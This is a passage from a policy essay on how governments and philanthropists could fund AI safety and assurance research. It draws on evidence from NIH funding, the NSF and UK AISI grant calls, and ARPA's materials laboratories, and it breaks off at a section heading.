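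The other prominent proposal came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists from China, North America and Europe. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the organisers' account of the September 2024 meeting in Venice, lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the participants. All three have won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Former heads of state joined for the later part of the meeting. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes creating Global AI Safety and Verification Funds and increasing them to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development.

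The Venice statement gives more weight to independence than the *Science* paper does. It calls for methods that let states check a developer's test results, and whether promised safeguards are in place, without learning the developer's secrets. States might later use similar methods to verify treaties by checking one another's declarations about large training runs. A state is unlikely to trust a method that its rival paid for and designed alone, so the statement calls for many governments and philanthropists to fund the work and for international teams to try to break the results. It also calls on corporations to help make the funds possible, which is hard to reconcile with independence unless the companies have no say over the grants.

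"A significant fraction" is even less precise than "a third". Both proposals are reasonable as statements that the present share is much too low, but neither addresses how fast a funder could reach its target without wasting money, which depends on how researchers respond to the funding.

### The price of a new subject

Most of the researchers a new programme needs are already working on something else. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) measured how much money it takes to get scientists to change topic, using applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Scientists usually bring the NIH their own ideas, but it also issues targeted calls, each setting aside roughly $2m to $3m for a narrow topic such as brain tumours in children. Some calls follow requests from Congress. NIH staff told Myers that others fill "portfolio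 gaps", areas where the agency had no active grants.

To see how far a scientist would have to move, Myers compared the text of each call with the scientist's earlier papers. He used an algorithm that the US National Library of Medicine developed for finding related articles. It scores the similarity of documents a and b as

Sim(a, b) = Σ w_j(a) × w_j(b), where w_j(x) = λ_j(x) × √(1/f_j).

The sum runs over all topics j. The term λ_j(x) rises with the number of times topic j appears in document x, and f_j is how common the topic is in the whole literature. Multiplying the two weights turns the square roots into 1/f_j, so rare topics count most. For example, if "neural network" appears in one paper out of ten and "bound propagation" in only one out of 10,000, a call and a researcher's papers that both mention "bound propagation" score 1,000 times as much as they would for mentioning "neural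 network" equally often.

Myers then looked at about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a funding call, of which about one in 1,800 led to an application. His model estimates how the chance of applying rises with the call's similarity to the scientist's work and with the money on offer, after allowing for the number of rivals the scientist could expect. If an extra $1m raises that chance as much as a given gain in similarity does, the gain is worth $1m to the scientist.

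Even small changes of research topic are expensive by this measure. Getting a scientist to move by one standard deviation, the typical spread in how close new projects are to old ones, takes a fourfold increase in expected funding. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same species would be an unusually close next project, and testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be an average one. The funder would have to offer four times the expected funding to make the second project as attractive as the first, even though the two look almost alike to an outsider. Expected funding is the size of the grant times the chance of winning it, so a funder could achieve the fourfold increase by doubling both.

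An earlier draft of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that that one-standard-deviation move would cost an extra $1m a year. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimated that a scientist would want about $4m to change direction by 30%, more than the NIH awards under any of its common types of grant. He also compared funded applicants with unfunded ones whose proposals were equally good but who applied when money was tighter. The funded applicants published more, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years.

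Targeted calls may still be worthwhile despite these results. The 2018 draft found that the costs and benefits of targeted and open research were about equal. The published version says the extra cost of targeted research "may be more than offset" because more productive scientists pursue the targeted grants. Scientists do change direction, but mostly to topics close to their existing work.

The dollar figures probably don't carry over to AI. A single piece of biomedical laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, while someone who moves from verifying software to verifying neural networks leaves no such equipment behind. But companies compete much harder for people who understand large models than for virologists. The importance of a researcher's distance from the topic of a call is more likely to carry over. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new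 directions* (2020), the effect of being in the top 1% for similarity to a call is about 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile.

A single call for proposals on "the safety of frontier AI" will therefore appeal mainly to people who already work on it. Several smaller calls, each written in the language of a neighbouring field, should bring in more newcomers. A funder could use one call to ask chip-security researchers for tamper-proof sensors, and another to ask medical statisticians how to estimate the rate of a failure that nobody has yet observed. Myers also knows of no grant whose sole purpose is to let a laboratory change its subject. An AI programme could try this cheaply by paying a researcher's salary for a year to read, visit and retrain, with no papers due at the end.

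### When money raises pay instead

Most spending on research and development goes on pay. If new researchers enter a field slowly, some of the extra money will therefore raise the pay of those already in it. Goolsbee (1998) used American wage data in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* to show that scientists' salaries rise significantly when the government spends more, especially in subjects close to defence such as physics and aeronautical engineering. *Rerouting the pork barrel* notes that mining and civil engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, saw no such rise. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research spending achieves may be 30% to 50% too high.

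When a field takes years to enter, a sudden budget increase can raise pay much more than it raises the number of researchers. Suppose the whole budget goes to pay, and every 1% rise in pay attracts e% more researchers. If the budget grows by a factor of m, the number of researchers grows by a factor of m^(e/(1 + e)) and pay grows by a factor of m^(1/(1 + e)). At first, e might be 0.25, so doubling the budget would add only 15% more researchers and raise pay by 74%. If e reaches 3 once students have had time to respond, the same doubling would add 68% more researchers and raise pay by 19%.

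One public programme is too small to change the salaries of AI researchers in general, which companies set, but it could easily raise pay for the few dozen people in a country who can already do a particular kind of assurance work, especially while private donors are also competing for them. The extra pay would be partly wasted, but it may also keep people at universities and persuade students to enter the subject.

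Goolsbee also warned that public money draws researchers away from private firms, because those firms have to match the higher pay. This matters less here than it did in his study. If a grant draws someone away from making models more capable, many funders would count that as a success. If it draws someone from a company's safety team, the amount of safety research stays about the same, but the researcher becomes independent of the developer and loses inside access to the model.

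### The NIH doubling and the slump after it

The NIH's whole budget has also risen quickly and then stopped growing. It went from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, a rise of 76% after inflation, compared with 40% over the decade before (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009, *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*). Growth then fell to 3% in 2004 and to zero by 2007. Because of inflation, the budget was worth 6.6% less in 2007 than in 2004, and it was forecast to be 13.4% below its 2004 peak by 2009.

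Laboratories had hired while funding was growing, and now they all needed grants at once. Between 2003 and 2006, the number of proposals for new projects rose from 18,738 to 22,150 while the number of awards fell from 4,526 to 3,612, so the success rate dropped from 24% to 16%. The rate for first submissions fell from 17% to 8%, so most successful applicants had to revise and resubmit, which could delay a project by about a year. Scientists responded by writing more proposals, which left them less time to review each other's.

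Young researchers suffered most. During the doubling, senior scientists took on many more postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts who do much of the laboratory work), but the number of scientists leading their own projects barely changed. About three-quarters of postdocs in the 1970s found academic jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen put the share at no more than 20% to 30% for postdocs of the 2000s. Part of that decline predates the doubling, as they acknowledge, but the NIH did not use the new money to reverse it.

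They found no clear sign that the doubling increased scientific output. Biomedical publications from American laboratories grew at a steady rate after 1999, and biomedicine's share of American scientific papers did not rise even though its share of the money did. This evidence is weak, because nobody knows what would have happened without the doubling and because counting papers ignores their quality, but it fits the view that the same money, spread more evenly over time, would have bought more research.

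Freeman and Van Reenen attribute this to adjustment costs that rise faster than the size of the change. Opening five new laboratories at once is likely to be more than five times as disruptive as opening one. Economists often assume that such costs grow with the square of the change, so expanding twice as fast causes four times the disruption each year.

The comparison with AI assurance is imperfect because the NIH was a very large, mature funder with many applicants, while some branches of assurance have hardly any, and a programme that starts from almost nothing has to grow quickly in percentage terms. It is also hard to tell how much of the harm came from the fast rise and how much from the sudden stop. But the political conditions for a surge do exist. Britain announced AISI's extra £120m two days after governments and companies worldwide had taken websites offline because AI models had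 found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, as The Straits Times reported. Governments that increase funding during a scare may not sustain it afterwards.

### Ten years under two budgets

A small model can bring these effects together. Suppose a government has £300m for assurance research over ten years. It can spend £48m a year for five years and then £12m a year for five more, or it can start at £12m and add £4m every year until it reaches £48m. The field has 30 researchers at the start. Each year,

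next year's researchers = those who stay + new PhDs who started five years ago + switchers,

up to the number that next year's budget can pay. The assumptions, with B for the year's budget in millions of pounds, are:

- One researcher in ten leaves every year.
- Three-fifths of the budget pays researchers at £200,000 each, so it can support 3B of them. Anyone it cannot support leaves. If there are fewer than 3B, the surplus goes on higher pay and bigger laboratories.
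- One-fifth pays for PhD places at £200,000 each, set aside in full on the first day. That makes B new students a year, and half of them stay in the field when they graduate.
- One-fifth pays for switchers. Attracting S of them in one year costs £0.05m × S², because the later ones come from more distant subjects. Ten cost £5m and twenty cost £20m, so the programme gets S = 2√B.

In the first year of the sudden budget, 27 of the 30 researchers stay and about 14 people switch into the field, for a total of about 41. The gradual budget has a quarter of the money but attracts half as many switchers, for a total of about 34.

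| Year | Sudden: budget | Sudden: researchers | Gradual: budget | Gradual: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £48m | 30 | £12m | 30 |
| 2 | £48m | 41 | £16m | 34 |
| 3 | £48m | 51 | £20m | 39 |
| 4 | £48m | 59 | £24m | 44 |
| 5 | £48m | 67 | £28m | 49 |
| 6 | £12m | 36 | £32m | 61 |
| 7 | £12m | 36 | £36m | 74 |
| 8 | £12m | 36 | £40m | 89 |
| 9 | £12m | 36 | £44m | 104 |
| 10 | £12m | 36 | £48m | 121 |

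The sudden budget is slightly ahead for the first five years. By then it has cost £240m, against £100m for the other budget, and has 67 researchers instead of 49. It has also funded 248 researcher-years of work against 195, so the extra £140m has bought 53 researcher-years at £2.6m each.

Year 6 is much worse, because the first 24 PhDs who want to stay in the field graduate just as the budget falls. Together with those who stayed and the latest switchers, they bring the total to nearly 100 people, but the budget can pay only 36. Another 24 graduates who want to stay arrive in each of the next four years, and most find no job in the field. Over the decade, the gradual budget produces 644 researcher-years and the sudden one produces 428.

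These assumptions favour the gradual plan. A cut of three-quarters is far deeper than anything the NIH suffered, and the gradual budget ends high by design. If other funders supported half of the people whom the sudden programme could no longer pay, it would finish with about 61 researchers instead of 36, still only half of the gradual plan's 121. The gradual plan compares less well with a level budget of £30m a year, which reaches 90 researchers by year 7 and stays there. The level budget produces about 660 researcher-years, slightly more than the gradual plan, though it ends with fewer researchers. So avoiding a collapse in funding matters more than exactly how fast the budget grows.

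The ranking could reverse if the most important decisions about advanced AI will come within five years. Research done in year 3 may then be worth several times as much as research done in year 9, and the sudden budget's small early lead could justify its cost. Governments that expect decisions that soon should spend early and put more of the money into things that can help in less than five years, such as computing power, short training schemes and grants to researchers in the nearest fields. Extra PhD places would help little, because the first students would graduate too late.

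A government can avoid most of the choice between a sudden and a gradual budget by letting the programme keep unspent money. By each year of the example, the sudden budget has provided at least as much money in total as the gradual one, so a director who could save the surplus could copy the gradual plan, or spend a little faster wherever good people turned up. Under many public budgets, programmes must return unspent money at the end of the year, which pushes directors to spend quickly on people already in the field. For a young field, permission to carry money forward may be worth more than a larger first-year budget.

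Freeman and Van Reenen suggest a similar safeguard for universities. Each grant would include a small extra payment that the university must keep in a stabilisation fund and use to support researchers when public spending levels off. They also suggest favouring younger applicants over equally good older ones, because younger researchers have more years to use what they learn. In a field where a few hundred people do most of the work, those years are a large part of the benefit of funding.

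A funder could base its first budget on the number of teams it would gladly support today, plus the groups in nearby fields that might switch to AI risk, and then commit to raising the total by perhaps a quarter each year, about as fast as the field has grown. It could raise the budget faster when good proposals go unfunded and more slowly when the same few laboratories keep winning larger grants. The long-run aim could still be a third of all AI research spending, but a funder that tried to reach it in two years would mostly be paying more for the researchers it already funds.

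## Running an open call for university projects

The most common way to spend such a budget is an open call. The funder publishes a subject and a set of rules, researchers propose projects, reviewers rank the proposals, and the winners receive project grants, each paying one team for one piece of work. This is useful in a young field because the funder doesn't have to know in advance who has the best ideas. The funder still needs to write a call that attracts the right people and find reviewers who can recognise a good proposal. American and British funders did this quite differently.

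### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) invited proposals on the safety of "learning-enabled systems", meaning systems with a machine-learning component, such as a car that steers by neural network. The call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20m in two equal rounds. Teams could ask for up to $800,000 over three years or up to $1.5m over four. Open Philanthropy contributed $5m of the total. Its staff could watch the review and read the panel's summaries, but NSF alone chose the winners.

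NSF wanted *end-to-end* safety, so a guarantee had to cover the whole system. Proving that a self-driving car's network recognises pedestrians in fog would not be enough if the car might still brake too late. Each team had to state its safety property in plain English, list the conditions under which the property would hold, and offer a technique for establishing how far the system met it. Teams had to test the technique in simulations, prototypes and real systems. NSF accepted that proof for every possible input might be impossible, and allowed teams to use systematically generated data from realistic but pessimistic conditions instead. It returned proposals for the larger grants without review if they included no experiment on an actual system.

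NSF ruled out work that made systems safer only as a side effect of making them more accurate, which excluded a lot of ordinary machine learning. It also ruled out research on protecting systems from attackers. That is a large omission for language models, because many of their known failures occur when a user tries to cause them.

NSF announced that the first round funded 11 projects for $10.9m, or about $1m each. A Princeton team would build a supervisor that watches robots and intervenes when they are about to do something unsafe. Researchers at the University of Virginia would generate rare but realistic traffic situations that make self-driving software fail, then improve the software to prevent those failures. Virginia Tech and Berkeley would stress-test systems that help run power grids. Several other teams worked on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Only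 two of the 11 projects, one at Harvard and one shared by UCLA and the University of Illinois, were mainly about generative AI, the technology behind chatbots.

The wording of the call probably explains part of this. Engineers who verify controllers for robots and power grids could meet NSF's requirements with methods they already had. Someone who studied language models would have struggled to state a precise end-to-end property, for the same reasons that nobody can yet specify what "tidy up the patient files" allows. A funder that insists on rigorous evidence will mostly attract people who can already produce it for the systems they study. This approach is a sensible way to improve the safety of power grids, but it did little for the study of frontier models.

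The second round had about $9m left to spend. Its deadline, in January 2024, was the programme's last, according to the trade site Potomac Officers Club. CPS-VO, an online community for researchers who study computer-controlled physical systems, lists a project on combining two kinds of learning under the programme's label. The project was not among the first 11, so it probably won its grant in the second round. NSF has since archived the programme's page, which lists no later call. The first grants should run out in 2026 or 2027. NSF wanted to create a community of researchers, so it required the winners to meet every year and encouraged them to bring their students, but two rounds of grants gave that community little time to develop.

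### The Alignment Project

AISI opened its own call, the Alignment Project, on 30 July 2025. It started with £15m from governments, philanthropists and companies, including some AI developers, and partners who joined later raised the total to £27m.

Its research agenda is much broader than NSF's. Proposals could address how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, or how to design systems that do not attempt them. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides these two problems into questions for different disciplines and suggests that readers go straight to their own. Because it is hard for researchers to change subject, this was a good way to attract newcomers. An economist, for example, could start from a question in economics. UK AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrates. One outside reader, in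 *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, found the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad".

The application had two stages. The first was a short form with two statements of up to 500 words each and a budget of up to 200 words (UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*). AISI's researchers judged the forms on relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and the team's ability to deliver. Each shortlisted team then worked for about four weeks with one of these researchers, called a research sponsor, who helped improve its methods, plan and budget. The sponsor did not sit on the panel that judged the full proposal, because AISI did not want sponsors to argue for their own teams (UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025)).

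UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That is about 7.5% of all applications and 59% of those shortlisted. Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project* reports that the winners came from only eight countries. Grants normally ranged from £50,000 to £1m and averaged about £450,000.

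AISI chose three projects to illustrate the range. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system called Scientist AI that tracks where its information came from and how far to trust it. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI. One of their questions is what an AI system should remember and forget, a choice that designers of human institutions never had.

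Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying *optimisers*, the procedures that adjust a model's numbers during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but nobody can predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The Stanford team's optimiser should follow a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training away from misaligned solutions.

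The agenda reached people whom NSF's call would not have reached, but the grant terms did less to keep them. AISI recommended projects of 6 to 24 months and would not pay for training, because it expected teams to have the skills already. A grant could pay a PhD student for work on the project but could not fund a full four-year PhD. If the lead researcher moved to another university, the funding agreement ended. These terms suit an established group with an available postdoc. They are difficult for a new lecturer who has to recruit someone first, although AISI did allow later start dates.

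In February 2026, UK AISI said that applications for the next round of *The Alignment Project* would open that summer. By August, it was saying on the project's website that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grant schemes. No new call appears to have followed by early December, despite the extra money promised to AISI in October. This was particularly bad for the roughly 740 unsuccessful applicants, because AISI had told them they could revise their proposals for future rounds. Some of them were probably newcomers who had spent weeks reading about alignment for the first time, and a second round would have been a cheap way to keep their interest.

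### Two smaller British schemes

AISI had run two smaller schemes before the Alignment Project. The Systemic Safety Grants opened in October 2024 and paid for research on protecting hospitals, courts, financial markets and other parts of society from failures of the AI they use. The government promised £8.5m in several phases, with £4m in the first (the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*). The grants were 12-month seed awards of up to £200,000, and AISI planned larger ones later. More than 300 teams applied. Over 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI chose 20 (UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*). One winner is studying how hospitals can oversee the language models they use, and another is working out how to investigate AI accidents so that others can learn from them.

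The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025, with £5m for security and safety research anywhere in the world. In *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, the UK government promised to announce winners within 12 weeks and to favour work that would not happen without the grant. The fund closed to applications that August. AISI does not seem to have published a list of winners, so outsiders cannot judge the research it paid for.

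| Scheme | Opened | Money | Largest usual award | Applications | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | February 2023 | $20m in two rounds | $1.5m | – | 11 in the first round |
| Systemic Safety Grants | October 2024 | £4m in the first phase | £200,000 | 300+ | 20 |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £5m | £200,000 | – | – |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £27m | £1m | 800+ | 60 |

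### What failed applications cost

Failed applications take up researchers' time, so the Alignment Project's 7.5% success rate is not purely a sign of quality. If the short form took a team five working days, including finding collaborators and talking to the university's finance office, and the full proposal took another 20, the unsuccessful teams spent about 4,500 days in total. About 700 of them failed at the first stage, and 41 failed at the second after 25 days' work. That is about 20 working years of 220 days each. At £200,000 a year, the time was worth about £4m, compared with £27m in grants.

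If all 800 teams had written full proposals instead of filling in the short form, the 740 unsuccessful ones would have spent about 84 years of work between them, worth nearly £17m. In practice, a longer form would have deterred some teams, and not only weak ones.

Small grants do worse on this measure, because an application for £200,000 takes nearly as long to write as one for £1m. If each application for a Systemic Safety Grant took ten days, the 280 unsuccessful ones cost about £2.5m in researchers' time, while the scheme gave out only £4m.

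Economists have a simple model of why applicants put in so much work. Suppose that n equally good teams compete for one grant, which is worth V to the winner after the cost of doing the research. Each team decides how much work to put into its proposal, and its chance of winning is its share of all the work that the teams put in. If team i's work is worth x_i, its expected gain is

V × x_i / (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n) − x_i.

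A team will add work until one more pound's worth raises its expected winnings by only a pound. When every team does this, each spends

x = V(n − 1)/n²,

and all of them together spend V(n − 1)/n. If ten teams compete for a grant worth £50,000 to the winner, each spends £4,500. Together they spend £45,000, so the competition uses up 90% of what the grant was worth to the team that won it. With 100 teams the figure is 99%.

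The model makes competition look worse than it is, because the public may gain far more from the research than the winner does, and some of the work on a proposal is planning the team would have needed anyway. But the model explains why a word limit helps everyone, since all the teams spend less time polishing their proposals and their chances of winning stay about the same.

A *partial lottery* also reduces the incentive to polish proposals. Reviewers reject those that are not good enough to fund, and a draw helps to choose among the rest. If half of each team's chance comes from an equal draw and half from the contest, the teams in the model spend £22,500 instead of £45,000.

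Whether this is a good trade depends on how well reviewers can rank the proposals that pass. If their first choice is better than their fiftieth, a draw wastes what they know. In assurance research, they can probably spot a hopeless proposal but not say whether a good idea in economics is better than a good idea in learning theory. A lottery could also attract more weak applications, since any proposal that passes has a fair chance of funding. It would have to come early to save much time, because a draw among the Alignment Project's 101 shortlisted teams would have come after they had all done the most time-consuming part of applying.

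A funder could reasonably pay for the clearly best proposals and draw lots among those near the cut-off that reviewers cannot separate. The draw would also let the funder measure what the grants achieved by comparing winners and losers a few years later, because the two groups would be equally good on average at the start. An ordinary competition does not allow this comparison, because reviewers choose the winners they judge to be better.

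### Finding reviewers in a small field

NSF normally sends each proposal to between three and ten outside experts. Even three would be hard to find for a call on alignment. The worldwide count of technical AI safety workers was about 600. Three reviews for each of 800 applications would mean an average of four per worker, and many of them would be applicants themselves.

AISI used its own staff for the first stage, and its timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the results. If two people had spent 20 minutes each on every form, the work would have taken about 14 full-time staff the whole week. The drawback is that one institution's taste decides the outcome for 87% of applicants, and AISI gave them no individual feedback. Its agenda is also most detailed on the subjects its own teams and collaborators work on.

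Outside experts bring conflicts of interest in a field this small. Bengio helps guide the Alignment Project as an adviser, and LawZero, which he founded, won one of its grants. AISI said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, and nothing suggests that Bengio judged the application. A funder that excluded everyone with such a connection would lose many of the people who best understand the subject.

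Applicants could also review each other's proposals, a method called distributed peer review, so that the supply of reviewers grows with the number of applications. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, is extending this method to more of its busiest competitions from October 2026. UKRI is also testing whether its staff can reject some proposals before outside review. A funder can reduce applicants' incentive to mark down their rivals by giving them proposals from a group they are not competing with. A harder problem in a call designed to attract newcomers is that most of the reviewers would also be new to the subject.

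Assurance research would be better served by giving each proposal one reviewer from the applicant's discipline and one who works on AI safety. A statistician can tell whether a new way to estimate rare failures is sound, and a safety researcher can tell whether anyone testing a model could use it. The funder should require a pass from both, because if it averaged their scores, a brilliant theorem about an irrelevant problem would do well.

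### Topic, size and old work under a new label

A broad topic brings in more disciplines, but the winners' work may have little in common. Mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists all hold grants from the Alignment Project, and few of them will work on the same problems, whereas entrants to the neural network verification contest do. A call is probably too broad if, after two years, no team has used another team's results. A call that is too narrow will attract few applications, mostly from laboratories the funder already knows. The success rate will then be high, so funders should check how many applicants are new before treating a high rate as good news.

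Small grants let a funder try many ideas. But most university teams cannot hire anyone good for only 12 months, so they tend to use people they already employ, who go back to their old work when the money ends. Grants of $1m or more over three or four years can support a new researcher for long enough to learn the subject. Large grants also concentrate the money, and if the same few professors keep winning, the funder is supporting careers that were already secure. For a first call, a sensible plan would be a few dozen short grants with a simple application form, and a promise that the best teams can then apply for a long one. The Systemic Safety Grants had roughly this plan, but the larger awards do not appear to have followed.

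The worst outcome is that researchers relabel their existing work as safety research. An applicant with a method for making image classifiers more accurate, for example, need only add a paragraph about its use in hospitals. The applicant may be honest, since accuracy does matter in a hospital, but the public pays for research that would have happened anyway. To prevent this, the Challenge Fund preferred work that needed the grant, but few applicants will admit that they could manage without the money.

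Reviewers can catch some relabelling by crossing out the words "safety" and "alignment" in a proposal and asking whether any experiment would have to change. NSF's rules had a similar effect, since a team without a stated safety property could not get through review. But the rules did not prevent another kind of relabelling, in which people who already worked on the safety of robots won grants to continue that work. Those projects may be excellent, but a funder that wants to enlarge the field has to know whether it is paying for newcomers or for people already in it. It can ask each applicant to name the closest paper they have already published and say how the project would differ.

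The Stanford project on optimisers is a harder case. Silverstein and a colleague developed the method before the grant, and part of the plan is to test whether a change to the transformer speeds up training and improves the model, which any AI company would like to know. The team will also examine whether the method can steer training towards aligned solutions, and only that part clearly needs a safety grant. AISI pays its grants monthly, in arrears, after teams report on agreed milestones. It could make the steering experiment an early milestone, so that the team cannot spend the whole grant on making training faster.

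## Founding long-lived research centres

Most teams funded through an open call need another grant within a few years. Some of the work that assurance research depends on takes longer, or costs more than one team can pay. Suppose researchers want a realistic simulated hospital for testing AI agents, with thousands of patient records, clerks who answer messages and an administrator's password in an old email. Maintaining it might take three engineers for years, at a total of £450,000 a year. This alone would use up an average Alignment Project grant in twelve months. Ten teams in the same building could share the engineers at £45,000 a year per team.

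A *block grant* allows this kind of sharing. The funder gives an institution funding for several years, and the institution divides it among people, equipment and projects. It can keep technicians on after a project ends and put statisticians, doctors and computer scientists on the same corridor. The National Academies' *History of the Development of Interdisciplinary Materials Research Centers* lists another expected benefit, flexibility for established researchers who want to change subject. A centre's director could pay for a year of retraining without waiting for a special grant. The funder, however, gives up most of its control over which projects the money supports.

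American materials science is the best-known field that developed around block grants, but people still disagree about how much the grants contributed to its growth.

### The Interdisciplinary Laboratories

In the 1950s the American government needed materials for rockets and nuclear reactors that nobody knew how to make. Physicists, chemists and metallurgists each understood part of how solids behave, but they worked in separate departments. Baker, in *Advances in Materials Research and Development*, describes a wide gulf between academic science and engineering at the time. Robert Sproull, a physicist who later directed the defence research agency ARPA, writes in the same book that poor materials kept frustrating the mathematician John von Neumann, an adviser to the Atomic Energy Commission. When von Neumann asked what was holding the science back, he was told that there were too few people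 and that universities lacked the facilities to train more.

Early in 1956 MIT, Penn State, Caltech and Illinois each proposed a materials research institute. The government turned them all down, partly because officials doubted that it should put up buildings on university campuses. Support for such institutes grew much stronger after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. An Air Force study suggested a single National Materials Laboratory instead. Sproull recalls that nearly everyone opposed this, mostly because it would have moved existing specialists around without training any new ones.

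In 1959 a committee of federal agencies surveyed twelve universities that produced over half of the country's PhDs in materials. According to *The Interdisciplinary Laboratory Program in Materials Sciences* (Yost and Vicars, 1962), an account by two officials at ARPA (now DARPA), the committee proposed spending an extra $21m a year to raise the output of PhDs by about 75% over several years. The Atomic Energy Commission had pushed for such a programme for years, but it could sign contracts for only one year at a time, and universities would not borrow for a building or appoint permanent professors on that basis. The Department of Defense could sign contracts for five years, so it took charge and gave the job to ARPA.

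In the first year, 34 universities asked for a total of about $150m. ARPA visited eight of them, and in July 1960 it signed contracts with Cornell, Pennsylvania and Northwestern. By 1962 it had added MIT, Harvard, Brown, Chicago, Stanford, Illinois, Purdue, Maryland and North Carolina. It favoured universities that had grown steadily, because Yost and Vicars feared that expanding too fast would force a university to accept weaker staff and students. ARPA also gave 79 universities a total of $7.7m for equipment, which helped to console some of those it had turned down.

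Each contract ran for four years, and ARPA could extend it by a year every year. A laboratory that lost its renewal would therefore still have three years' money. The universities put up the buildings, and ARPA repaid a tenth of the construction cost each year for up to ten years. It did not pay the interest, and the payments would stop if the contract did. If ARPA had ended the contract after six years, a university with a $5m building would have had to cover the remaining $2m itself. Several university presidents were nervous about this, but the government kept all its commitments.

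ARPA left each university to divide the money. The laboratories bought electron microscopes and crystal-growing equipment that no single professor could have afforded, and students from different departments met while using them. Sproull thought these unplanned meetings were central to the programme's success. According to Sproull, a laboratory's director could also turn down a powerful professor without causing a serious conflict, because most established researchers got most of their money from other agencies.

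By 1970 it had become politically difficult for the Department of Defense to pay for university research that had no direct military purpose. NSF took over the centres in 1972 and renamed them Materials Research Laboratories. Their budget fell from $17.2m in 1971 to $12.1m in 1974, and the number of faculty members fell from about 600 to 400 by 1985.

### What each PhD cost

The programme's best-funded year under ARPA was 1969, when it received $18.97m. Nearly 600 faculty members and 2,385 graduate students took part, and the universities awarded 360 doctorates. That works out at about $8,000 per student and $53,000 per PhD. American consumer prices have risen roughly ninefold since then, so in today's money the programme cost about $170m that year, or $72,000 per student and $470,000 per PhD.

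These figures exclude other agencies' funding for the same people's research. According to Schwartz, whose chapter supplies the 1969 numbers, ARPA and NSF spent $419m on the laboratories between 1960 and 1985. An estimated 3,000 people earned PhDs there with most of their funding from the block grants. That is very roughly $900,000 per PhD in today's money.

The money also bought research, microscopes and buildings, but a funder who only wants more PhDs can get them for much less. The example ten-year budget set aside £200,000 for each student, and doctoral training centres exist to provide many such places. A research centre is worth its higher price only if the shared equipment and mix of disciplines produce something that separate grants would not.

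### How much the laboratories achieved

DARPA takes a good deal of credit for founding materials science. Detor (2025), in *DARPA's Breakthrough R&D in Materials and Manufacturing*, presented nearly the same 1969 figures, with the budget at $18.7m, under the heading "Founding of the Materials Science Field". Changes in the names of university departments are consistent with that claim. In 1964, only 11 of 69 American departments in the subject had "materials" in their main title, while 31 were departments of metallurgy. By 1985, there were 51 materials departments and 17 metallurgy departments.

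The number of graduates fits it less well. In the 1970s a National Academy of Sciences committee found that master's and doctoral degrees in the traditional materials departments had grown by 12% to 13% a year through the 1960s. At that rate output rises by 75% in about five years, so the field probably reached its target. But degrees in engineering as a whole grew just as fast without a similar laboratory programme, so the twelve laboratories may not have caused the growth. The comparison is a little unfair to ARPA, because only 19% of the laboratories' faculty belonged to metallurgy or materials departments. Physicists and chemists made up 60%, and their students would not appear in the count.

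The committee also found few papers with authors from more than one discipline, although joint work was the main reason for the programme. Departments still decided who got promoted. *Data on U.S. Materials Research Laboratories* (Roy and Devon, 1990) reports that many faculty members gained less prestige from interdisciplinary work than from work in their own subject. The most productive centres produced about ten times as much as the least productive, in both papers and degrees. NSF dealt with part of the problem after 1972 by requiring the laboratories to run projects that needed at least two disciplines, in addition to doing excellent science.

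Even the main evaluation is disputed. NSF hired the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research contractor, to compare the laboratories with similar universities without one. According to Schwartz, MITRE found more major achievements at the laboratories. Roy and Devon cite the same study as evidence that researchers did about equally well with and without block grants. Roy's university, Penn State, was not one of ARPA's twelve, and the defenders mostly came from inside the programme. Sproull jokes that all experiments in education succeed because their promoters evaluate them. He thinks it would be fairer to test whether the same money would have done more as ordinary grants, but nobody has done so.

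Individual cases give better evidence that block grants paid for things other grants would not. Cornell physicists wanted to study matter at a few thousandths of a degree above absolute zero, but an ordinary NSF programme rejected their request, so the Cornell laboratory paid for the work. Ordinary grants followed several years later, after the group had built its equipment and observed unexpected changes of state. *From materials science to nanotechnology* (2013), a history of Cornell's centres, adds that the laboratory produced engineers who founded other centres, including a national facility in 1977 for making extremely small structures.

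The programme probably did not produce many more scientists than general federal spending would have, but it seems to have changed what they learned and whom they worked with. A similar change in training would be a reasonable aim for AI assurance, because the number of AI researchers is growing quickly anyway and hardly any of them train alongside safety engineers.

### British centres

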